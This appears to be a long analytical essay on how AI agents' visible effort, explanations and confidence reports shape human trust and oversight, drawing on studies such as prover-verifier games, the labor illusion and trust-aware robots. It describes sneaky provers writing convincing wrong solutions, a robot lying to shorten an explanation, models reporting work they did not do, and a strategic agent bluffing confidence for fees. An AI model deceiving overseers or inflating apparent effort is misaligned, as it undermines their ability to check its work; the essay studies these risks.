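A language model that writes out its solution to a problem faces much the same choice. The working that is most likely to reach the right answer may be hard for a reader to check, and a version that is easy to check may be right less often. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. (They call easily checked solutions legible, though here the reader is working out whether an answer is right, not what the goal is.)

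The researchers first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged these more slowly and less accurately than the ones the model wrote before this training.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write checkable solutions by means of a game with repeated rounds:

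1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

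The verifier gradually became harder to fool. People working under the time limit also got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although only a model had checked solutions during training. They got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as easily as those from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the first model and 80% for the second, which is far more than a slight loss.

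Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated how much accuracy a model loses by making its solutions checkable, because the model had to use the same text to work out the solution and to present it. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second write up the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver for accuracy alone, then training a translator to make its solutions checkable without changing the final answer.

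The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A model trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3%. That gap may overstate the new method's advantage, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They also used small, fairly old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Still, the result is good evidence that most of the loss in accuracy came from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be easy to check.

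For a coding agent, this suggests doing the work the most reliable way and writing the explanation afterwards. But a good write-up may reveal little about how the agent worked. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't follow the solver's reasoning. Their translations kept the answer 99.8% of the time. A reader can use such a translation to check the answer, but not to judge how carefully the solver worked.

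### When explaining is not better

A separate explanation may let an agent keep its best plan with almost no loss of accuracy. Whether the agent should always do this depends on how much effort the explanation takes to follow and whether the observer believes it.

Suppose the owner in the billing case expects to see routine tests and will run them personally if the agent skips them without a good reason. The agent can run the tests, for a task value of 95, or skip them, for a task value of 96, and add a note explaining that they don't touch the faulty code. Suppose also that the owner's effort in reading the note subtracts 0.3 points, and that an owner who doesn't believe it runs the tests, which subtracts another 4. Skipping the tests and adding the note is then better only if the owner believes the note more than 82.5% of the time.

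The case for explaining is stronger when the agent makes repeated repairs. Conforming loses a point on every repair, but if the owner accepts the note and remembers it, the agent may need to write it only once. Over ten repairs, conforming would lose 10 points, compared with 0.3 for a single note.

But in an emergency the observer may have no time to read an explanation. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend explicable plans when an explanation would overload someone in a critical situation, or when the agent can't communicate. A robot may also have too much to explain at once. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that after a software update, a robot could introduce some of its new manoeuvres and otherwise keep to the old ones, to avoid alarming its user.

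A true explanation may not be enough, either. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, had 22 people play the robot and justify its routes by correcting a teammate's faulty map. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections alone were enough, and many added comments in their own words. MEGA is built on the assumption that an observer who receives the right facts will accept the plan.

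A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes a robot that takes a roundabout route to a swimming pool because rubble blocks two passages. To explain the route honestly, the robot has to make two corrections to its supervisor's map. It could instead justify the route with a single change, by falsely claiming that a certain door doesn't exist. A planner that minimised the length of its explanations would therefore choose the lie unless it were restricted to true explanations. MEGA has this restriction, since it only moves the observer's model towards the agent's own. A language model that writes freely has no such built-in restriction, and some models report work they did not do.

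Conforming avoids false statements but can leave a false belief in place. In the same story, the robot could climb over the rubble and arrive by the route the supervisor expected. The supervisor would see nothing unusual, would keep trusting a map the robot knew was wrong, and might send a person down the same corridor. Short explanations have a milder version of this problem because they correct only the errors that matter for the current plan. In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's story, the supervisor later notices a collapsed wall that seems to offer a quicker way in, and the robot has to explain that this way is also blocked.

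However, an agent can combine the two remedies. A robot that takes the expected route because its supervisor is too busy to listen can still report the rubble once the emergency is over.

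## What people infer from visible effort

The owner of the billing program may not be able to tell a good repair from a bad one, but can see that the agent's log is long. People in that position often judge quality by apparent effort, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments that varied how long people were told something had taken to make.

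In one experiment, people read a poem and were told it had taken the poet either 4 or 18 hours. Those who were told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, people judged two paintings. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as everyone else.

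The remaining experiment used pictures of medieval armour. People rated a piece more highly if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. So people rely on effort most when they can't see the quality for themselves, and an owner who can't read code can see very little of the repair's quality.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023). They replicated the result for the paintings but not, in their first attempt, the result for the poem, and a revised second attempt at the poem had mixed results. One possible reason is that people who judged the paintings could compare 4 hours with 26, while each reader of the poem heard only one number and may not have known whether 18 hours was a lot. If so, a long log would impress an owner mainly when the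 owner can compare it with a shorter one.

To infer quality from effort, people also need to believe that effort produces good work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some people that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Only those reminded of effort inferred high quality from long hours. Asking about the artist's talent before the quality of the art was enough to change the inference. The effect may reverse for everyday creative work, such as amateur drawings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an "effort-derogation effect" in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*. An owner could likewise read the billing log as evidence that the agent was thorough or that it struggled with an easy job.

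### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) studied people waiting for a computer. They built an imitation travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Some got the results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a running display of the sites searched and the fares found. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

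On a seven-point scale of perceived value, the site averaged 5.36 when it displayed its work and 4.96 when it didn't. Ratings generally fell as the wait got longer, but they were higher with the display at every wait length. People value a service more when they see its work, even when the result is the same, an effect called the labor illusion.

Buell and Norton then had 118 people use two rival sites and choose between them. One site returned results instantly, and the other made them wait. The table shows the share who chose the slower site.

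| Wait | Progress bar only | Work displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42% | 62% |
| 60 seconds | 23% | 63% |

The display clearly made people more willing to wait. It is less certain that most people prefer a wait with a display to no wait at all. The four groups averaged only about 30 people, so 62% in one group could easily arise by chance from an even split.

An obvious explanation is that people learn from the display how many sites the computer is searching. To test this, Buell and Norton showed some people a list of roughly 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. These people guessed that the computer had searched 53 sites on average, while people who watched the running display guessed 28. Yet people with the list valued the service less, at 4.49 against 5.13. (People who waited with neither gave it 3.82, and those who got instant results gave it 4.76, or 4.97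 if they had seen the list.)

Buell and Norton conclude that people who watch the work feel that the company is trying hard for them, which makes them grateful and leads them to value the service more. Their statistical model is consistent with that sequence, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the displays. People answered all the questions after the search, so a good general impression could have raised every answer. The effort questions also asked about the website's expertise and thoroughness, which are closer to quality than to effort.

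The amount of work the site did seemed to matter little. In an experiment with 116 people, the site searched either 3 or 36 other sites in 30 seconds. Displaying the work raised average perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89, while searching 36 sites instead of 3 made no significant difference. But among people who saw the display, the average was 4.65 for 3 sites and 5.16 for 36. A larger study might well find that people respond to the amount of work when they can watch it.

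The quality of the result mattered much more. Buell and Norton had 280 people try an imitation dating website that gave everyone a match with the same compatibility score, 96.4%. The match's photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. These are the ratings of the service after no wait or a 15-second wait:

| | No wait | Progress bar only | Work displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive photograph | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 |
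| Unattractive photograph | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

Compared with the progress bar alone, the display added about 1.0 when the photograph was attractive and subtracted about 0.8 when it was unattractive. People seem to have thought less of the service for searching so hard and finding so little. With average photographs, none of the separate comparisons was significant.

If the owners of billing programs reacted to repairs as these people did to dates, which is a large assumption, a visible log would raise the agent's average rating whenever more than about 43% of its repairs were good. An agent that is right 95% of the time would be rated well above what it would get without a log. But the few owners who found a mistake after reading a long log would be more annoyed than if they had seen no log.

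### Deliveries that finish busily

In a real service, showing customers the work can change how employees do it. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found that customers who could watch employees thought they were trying harder and valued the service more. Employees who could see the customers also felt more appreciated and were more willing to make an effort. Bray (2023), in *Operational Transparency*, quotes the results as a 22.2% rise in customers' ratings of quality and a 19.2% fall in throughput times. Customers may therefore have given higher ratings at least partly because the service really was faster.

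Bray's own study tests whether the timing of visible work matters. It covers 4.68 million packages that Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, handled in 2017. Each package had between 4 and 10 tracked steps, such as entering or leaving a depot, which the customer could look up in an app. After delivery, the customer rated the service from 1 to 5.

Bray illustrates the pattern with two packages, chosen because they are extreme. One passed through three depots within a day of the order and then showed no activity for four days, and its customer gave the lowest rating. The other showed almost no activity for six days and then a steady run of updates. Its customer gave the highest rating, even though the package took about a day and a half longer to arrive than the first.

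Across the whole sample, customers gave higher ratings when the steps came late. For a 100-hour delivery, moving the average step from hour 20 to hour 80 raised the expected rating by about as much as delivering the package 27 hours sooner.

That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because speed barely affected ratings either. The gain was 0.049 of a point on the five-point scale, and 89% of the ratings were already 5. But the app sent no notifications, so the average includes customers who never looked at the tracking page, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

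A courier who is both late and rude could cause a quiet finish and a bad rating, even if the tracking page had no effect on the rating. Bray addressed this by using delays unrelated to the courier. Packages move little at weekends, for example, so those ordered on a Friday tend to start slowly, and those that arrive on a Monday tend to finish slowly. The gain from the same shift is 0.12 or 0.13 of a point in estimates based on the calendar, but only 0.02 in an estimate based on how long the warehouse took to hand over the package. All the estimates are positive and statistically significant, but their size depends on the method. The calendar estimates also assume that the day of the week doesn't itself affect ratings.

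Bray then repeated the analysis on 7.78 million deliveries that the first sample had left out. The pattern was the same, although it was weak for packages with guaranteed one-day delivery, where early and late steps are only hours apart.

Bray thinks people remember the end of an experience best. Customers who see early activity may also get their hopes up and be disappointed when it stops, and they probably check more often as the delivery date approaches. Whichever explanation is right, customers were responding to the order of events as well as to the service they got. A coding agent might get more credit for the same visible tests if it ran them last instead of first.

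### Waiting for a chatbot

People also have to wait for language models to respond, and they may interpret the delay as thinking. For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States use a chatbot for three writing or advice tasks. GPT-4o produced all the answers, but its first words appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. While they waited, people saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message saying that the model was thinking.

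| Delay | Thoughtfulness, out of 7 | Said they noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

People rated answers as significantly less thoughtful after a 2-second wait than after either longer wait. Usefulness ratings were highest after 9 seconds, at 6.44, compared with 6.19 after 2 seconds. The delay did not significantly change people's trust or their ratings of how clear and relevant the answers were, or how well the chatbot understood the task. It also had no detectable effect on how many requests people made or how often they copied the answers.

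The effects on thoughtfulness and usefulness were small, each explaining 3% to 4% of the variation. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and with that many tests one or two may look significant by chance. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) barely remains significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

The researchers also dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the fastest group and 4 seconds in the slowest, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

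Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Tan and colleagues expect these reactions to change as people get used to faster models. A nine-second pause may start to look like a fault if good answers usually arrive in two seconds.

Many chatbots now show text about their supposed thinking while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text on 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. One group saw no thinking text, another saw a short statement about being supportive and non-judgemental, and a third saw one about relying on evidence and expert knowledge. The statements stayed on screen for five seconds before the advice appeared.

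The researchers had a language model write the statements separately, with instructions to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, so the statements did not record how the chatbot had reached its advice. The researchers then used the same instructions to generate the advice for every group.

| | No thinking shown | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness, out of 100 | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
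| Understanding and trust, out of 100 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth, out of 7 | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence, out of 7 | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Supportive thinking made the chatbot seem significantly warmer and more empathetic than no thinking did, and expert thinking raised the score for understanding and trust. The differences in competence were not significant, and neither were those in whether people wanted to use the chatbot again. (For the overall empathy score, the paper prints a p-value of 0.0033, but the F-statistic beside it gives about 0.03, which is still significant.)

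People who saw no thinking also had no five-second pane, so comparing them with the thinking groups can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the wait. But the two thinking groups had the same pane, and supportive thinking scored higher than expert thinking for emotional responsiveness. That difference must come from the words, although it only narrowly reached significance (p = 0.047).

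Several people who were using a chatbot for their own problems said that the display made them expect better advice than they got. One wrote that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". People reacted to the dating site in much the same way.

### Working harder for a robot that tries

If people feel grateful for effort, they might also do more in return. Székely, Powell and colleagues tested this with a robot in *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment* (2019). People played a version of the video game Snake that got duller as each round went on. They could end a round whenever they liked, so the researchers measured commitment by how long players kept going. The players believed their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child.

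People kept playing longer when the robot's share of the work looked hard than when it looked easy. The researchers had staged the robot's work, so the players were responding only to the appearance of effort.

*Investing in commitment*, an earlier study by Székely and Michael (2018), used the same kind of game. People kept going longer if they thought a human partner had made an effort, but the study found no such increase when they knew that their partner was an algorithm without a body.

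The two results fit the idea that people repay effort only to something that seems human, and that a robot with a face and hands is human enough, but they don't establish it. The experiments differed in more than the partner's body, and no one has shown that the effect for iCub is significantly larger than the effect for the algorithm. A study that finds no effect may also have missed a small one. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a robot or a plain program that did the same work.

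Another iCub experiment is sometimes taken as further evidence that people respond to a robot's effort. In *An Adaptive Robot Teacher Boosts a Human Partner's Learning Performance in Joint Action*, also from 2019, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues had iCub and a person take turns teaching each other. When iCub repeated a demonstration, it either slowed down, as if taking trouble over the learner, or sped up. People learned better from the robot when it slowed down, and found it more helpful.

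But a slow demonstration is easier to follow whether or not anyone sees it as effort. The robot gave up time and the learner got a better lesson, so this case is more like the legible arm reaching for a cup than the robot in the Snake game.

### Movement that looks pointless

Extra activity can also make an agent look worse. Programs that learn to play video games often make their characters jitter. A character waiting for an opponent may twitch left and right many times a second, which looks stupid or broken to a human viewer even if the program goes on to win. The movement may not hurt the program's results, though, because many games don't deduct points for it and the character never gets tired.

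People and animals get tired, and needless movement uses energy and time, so someone skilled usually moves no more than the task requires. Viewers bring that expectation to the game. Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who expects the same efficiency and therefore takes a curve away from the red cup as evidence that the blue one is the goal. Jitter lengthens the path to every goal by about the same amount, so the viewer learns nothing about the goal and sees only wasted movement.

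The simplest defence of the program is that the viewer misjudges how much movement affects the score. Suppose going left and going right are both worth exactly 7 points in future score. The program's estimates might be 7.02 for left and 7.01 for right at one moment, and the reverse at the next. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will keep changing direction without losing any expected points.

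But the same jitter can also be a sign of poor estimates. Suppose right is really worth 7.1 and left 7.0, but the program's estimates are often off by 0.2. It will again keep switching, and now every step to the left loses 0.1. A viewer who thought the program looked confused would be correct. Jitter alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a viewer could watch what happens when the choice matters more. If the program jitters while waiting but moves steadily under attack, its estimates are probably good enough where it needs them, but they probably aren't if it still jitters under attack.

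A developer could remove most of the twitching by slightly penalizing the program for each change of direction. If the twitching was harmless, the game would look better and the program would lose almost no points. But if it came from poor estimates, the penalty could make the program look more decisive without improving the estimates, and viewers would lose a useful warning.

Jitter also suggests a limit to the labor illusion. People probably give credit for effort that seems directed at their task, not for activity alone. Visitors to the travel site watched a computer search for their own flights, so the activity had an obvious purpose. A twitching character is just as busy, but nobody can see what the movement is for. None of the experiments here compared activity with and without an obvious purpose side by side.

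### What the owner might do

For the owner of the billing program, the responses that matter are approving the repair, rechecking it or giving the agent more work. Most of these studies measured opinions, which can change without changing behaviour. Tan and colleagues' participants thought the slower answers were more thoughtful, but they didn't trust those answers more or use the chatbot differently. The best evidence of a change in behaviour is the choice between travel sites, but those participants were choosing how to search for an imaginary trip.

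The most dependable finding is that people rate a service more highly when they can see it working for them and the result is at least decent. Buell and Norton found this repeatedly, though only in simulations, and Bray found that visible activity slightly affects real customers' ratings. What people infer from the amount of effort is less consistent, and depends on whether they think the task calls for effort or talent and whether they can judge the result directly.

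The evidence that people will work harder for a robot that seems to try is much weaker. It comes from a single experiment with staged work, which justifies more experiments but isn't enough reason for a designer to make a robot slower or less reliable.

None of these studies measured whether people check an agent's work less after watching it make an effort, although the case for the billing log depends heavily on whether they do.

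## When visible effort justifies more trust

Suppose a long log persuades the owner of the billing program to check less. Whether that is good depends on how much trust the agent deserves. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people rely on machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as approving a repair without rechecking it.

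Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrust it when their trust falls short. Both can cause harm. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

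Trust can also be right on average but not very useful. An owner who gives every repair a 95% chance of being right is well calibrated about an agent that is right 95% of the time, but doesn't know which repairs to recheck. Lee and See call how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability its "resolution". A visible record is most useful when it improves resolution, because the owner can then check the doubtful repairs and leave the rest.

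### Following a robot that had got lost

People don't always adjust their trust when they see a system fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then staged a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier.

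Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how the bad robot guide went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While participants completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway participants had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

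The researchers suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure because they were under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The sample was also small. Even if one person in ten would refuse to follow a bad guide, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about a quarter of the time. The experiment also varied the robot's performance, not its visible effort. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an owner who trusts an agent too much will stop after seeing it make a mistake.

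### What a long log is worth as evidence

By Bayes' rule, a long log should change the owner's mind only to the extent that careful work produces long logs more often than careless work does.

Suppose 90% of careful runs and 30% of careless ones produce long logs, and the owner thinks a run is as likely to be careful as careless. Out of 200 runs, the 100 careful ones produce 90 long logs and the 100 careless ones produce 30. So 90 of the 120 long logs come from careful runs, and seeing a long log should raise the owner's belief that the run was careful from 50% to 75%.

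*belief in care = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75*

A short log should also lower the reader's belief that the run was careful, to 12.5%, because only 10 of the 80 short logs come from careful runs.

If every run produces a long log, perhaps because training has made every run look careful, then 100 of the 200 long logs come from careful runs, and the owner's belief that a given run was careful stays at 50%. The agent has still spent the time, and the owner can no longer use a short log as a warning sign.

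Even informative logs can't make an owner who reasons this way more trusting on average. Three-fifths of the runs raise the belief to 75% and two-fifths lower it to 12.5%, which averages 50%. Informative logs raise trust in careful runs and lower it in careless ones, on average. If a new display makes owners trust every repair more but the repairs are no better, the owners either trusted the agent too little before or trust it too much now.

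A long log can also indicate a difficult task. Suppose half of all repairs are hard, and the agent gets 98% of easy repairs right and 90% of hard ones, for an average of 94%. If 80% of hard repairs and 40% of easy ones produce long logs, two-thirds of long logs come from hard repairs. A repair with a long log is then right only 92.7% of the time, so the owner should trust it slightly less than the average repair.

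Real coding agents show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each run's steps that fell between the first and last time an agent wrote a test file. Across the six models, this share averaged 43% when the agent failed to solve the task and 38% when it succeeded. The agents also ran their tests more times per file on the tasks they failed. Hard tasks probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so this isn't evidence that testing does harm. But an owner who doesn't know how hard a task was can't separate the effect of testing from the effect of difficulty, and shouldn't take repeated testing as a good sign.

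### Signals that cost the careless more

Some displays are informative because they are hard to produce. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can learn anything from an applicant's education if applicants choose it partly to impress them. He answered that they can only if education is harder for less productive people to get, whether because it takes them more time, is more unpleasant, or costs them more money.

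In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y ÷ 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker who reaches the threshold gets 2 minus the threshold. Staying uneducated pays 1, so these workers don't bother if the threshold is above 1.
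- A more productive worker who reaches it gets 2 minus half the threshold. That is more than 1 if the threshold is below 2.

With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief about educated workers is correct. If education cost both groups y, everyone would meet a threshold below 1 and nobody would meet one above it, so the employer would learn nothing.

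An informative signal can still leave every worker worse off. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the threshold is 1.5. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 minus the 0.75 they spend on the signal, or 1.25. The employer can now tell the groups apart but gains nothing, because it still pays each worker what they produce. A display of effort raises total value only if someone makes a better decision because of it.

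For an AI agent, Spence's condition means that a display of effort must be harder for a careless agent to produce than for a careful one. Pauses, extra text and repeated tests mostly don't meet this condition.

- **Pauses.** A developer can add the same delay to any answer, as Tan and colleagues did in their latency experiment.
- **Extra text.** A language model can write a page about a check it skipped as cheaply as a page about one it ran. Where users pay by the token, the cost also falls on them and not on the agent's seller.
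- **Repeated tests.** Running the same test ten times costs an agent with a wrong repair no more than an agent with a right one. It is different if the test fails on wrong repairs, because an agent with a wrong repair then has to fix it, or fake the result, before it can show a pass.

### When writing became cheap

Job applications show what happens when a signal that used to take effort becomes easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

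Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models became common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the hiring platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less effort.

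Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals and less able workers tended to charge less.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived. Its data come from the same platform, so the two studies aren't independent. The fall was larger among experienced employers, and employers began relying more on workers' past jobs. Owners of coding agents may likewise learn to ignore long logs and look at track records, but inexperienced owners will probably take longer.

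### Evidence an owner can check

A reproducible test can be convincing even if it takes little effort. Suppose a customer's invoice shows the wrong total. The agent can give the owner a command that recreates the invoice under the old code, where the total is wrong, and under the new code, where it is right. The owner, or a program the owner trusts, can run it in seconds. An agent that hasn't fixed the fault can't honestly produce that result, however hard it works.

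If the test passes for every correct repair but only 20% of incorrect ones, a pass raises the chance that the repair is correct from 95% to 99%. A routine test that passes whether or not the repair is correct leaves the chance at 95%, even if the agent runs it a hundred times.

The owner still needs to know what the test can detect. Chen and colleagues found that when agents failed to solve a task, only about 21% of the runs of tests they wrote ended with an error code, slightly more than when they succeeded. These figures include runs from the middle of the work, so they don't show how often a final test passes. But they suggest that a run without errors is weak evidence of success when the agent wrote the test. A test that the owner chose, or that reproduces the customer's complaint, is harder to pass by accident.

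### The billing repair with rechecking

The full value of the log depends on how the owner responds to it. Suppose owners recheck 50% of quiet repairs and 10% of visible ones, that each recheck costs c points, and that it corrects any error it finds. (These rates are invented.)

Rechecking half of the quiet repairs corrects half of the 4% that are wrong, so 98% end up right. Rechecking a tenth of the visible repairs corrects a tenth of the 5% that are wrong, so 95.5% end up right.

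*quiet option = 98 − 0.5c*

*visible option = 95.5 − 0.1c*

The visible option saves 0.4c in rechecking and loses 2.5 points in quality, so it has the higher total value only if c is more than 2.5 ÷ 0.4, or 6.25. One of the 2.5 points comes from the agent's lower success rate, and the other 1.5 come from errors that the reassured owner no longer catches.

If a wrong repair does harm, for example by overcharging customers, the log has to save more. In general, c has to exceed 6.25% of the difference in value between a right repair and a wrong one, so the threshold doubles to 12.5 if a wrong repair is worth −100 instead of 0.

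The case for the log has another problem. Rechecking a quiet repair gains 4 points on average, because 4% of quiet repairs are wrong. An owner who loses more than 4 points by doing a recheck would do better never to recheck quiet repairs, and one who loses less should recheck them all. The last column shows what the quiet option is worth to an owner who follows that rule.

| Cost of a recheck | Quiet, half rechecked | Visible, a tenth rechecked | Quiet, best rechecking |
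|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| 6.25 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 96.0 |

When a recheck subtracts 10 points, the log is 1.5 points better than the owner's current habit, but only because it discourages rechecks that weren't worth making. The result would be better still if the owner stopped rechecking because of a reliable record of the agent's 96% success rate.

The case for the log is stronger if the owner can use it to decide which repairs to recheck. Suppose the visible tests flag 10% of repairs as doubtful, including four out of every five wrong ones, and the owner rechecks only the flagged repairs. The agent's repairs are still right only 95% of the time at first, but rechecking raises that to 99%. The visible option is then worth 99 − 0.1c, where c is the number of points lost for each recheck. That beats the quiet option with the best rechecking whenever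 c is between about 1.1 and 30. The owner does no more rechecks than before, but does them on the repairs most likely to be wrong.

### Starting with the bottles

People often deal with the same agent many times, so an agent might accept a small loss early to gain trust that leads to better results later. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* with a robot that cleared a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. A person working with the robot could let it move each object or step in and move the object themselves.

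| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that didn't account for trust reached for the glass first, because the glass was worth the most. People who didn't yet trust the robot often stopped it. The trust-aware robot estimated the person's trust from what had happened so far and planned ahead, so it moved the bottles first and left the glass until last.

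The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was wasted. Among 201 people who watched videos online, the trust-aware robot led to 31% fewer interventions on the glass and 54% fewer on the can. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, it led to 71% fewer interventions on the glass and none on the can. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments.

This is good evidence that building trust early can be worthwhile. But the robot gave up very little, since it only changed the order of the work. People also saw it succeed at real tasks instead of just looking busy, and they were right to trust it.

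Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would score −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The robot's best plan was to try the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be wary by the time it reached for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

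So a small loss can be worth accepting to lower trust as well as to raise it. Dropping bottles is a crude way to lower trust, and the researchers considered it partly because their robot arm couldn't speak. A coding agent can instead write that it is unsure about a repair.

### An agent that earns a fee when people trust it

The table-clearing robot and the person wanted the same result. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analysed an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Their game has two rounds, and each round goes like this:

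1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance.
2. It reports either high or low confidence.
3. The user either does the task, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or delegates it for a fee of 0.10. A completed task is worth 1.
4. The user finds out whether the agent can do the task only by delegating it.

With these values, which Arghal and colleagues used in their experiments, delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it finds most tasks easy or most tasks hard. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees.

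Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not all report honestly in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. A user who expected honesty would see a failure after a confident report as bad luck, so a strategic agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

How often it bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user's trust would survive a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would end that trust, the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next. Suppose it gives this round's fee a weight of δ and the next round's a weight of 1 − δ. A bluff on a hard task gains δ times the fee now, and 85% of the time it fails and loses 1 − δ times the fee later. Bluffing every time pays if δ is more than 0.85 × (1 − δ), which means more than about 0.46. A more patient agent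 bluffs on only some hard tasks. (These results are for a user who delegates only after a confident report.)

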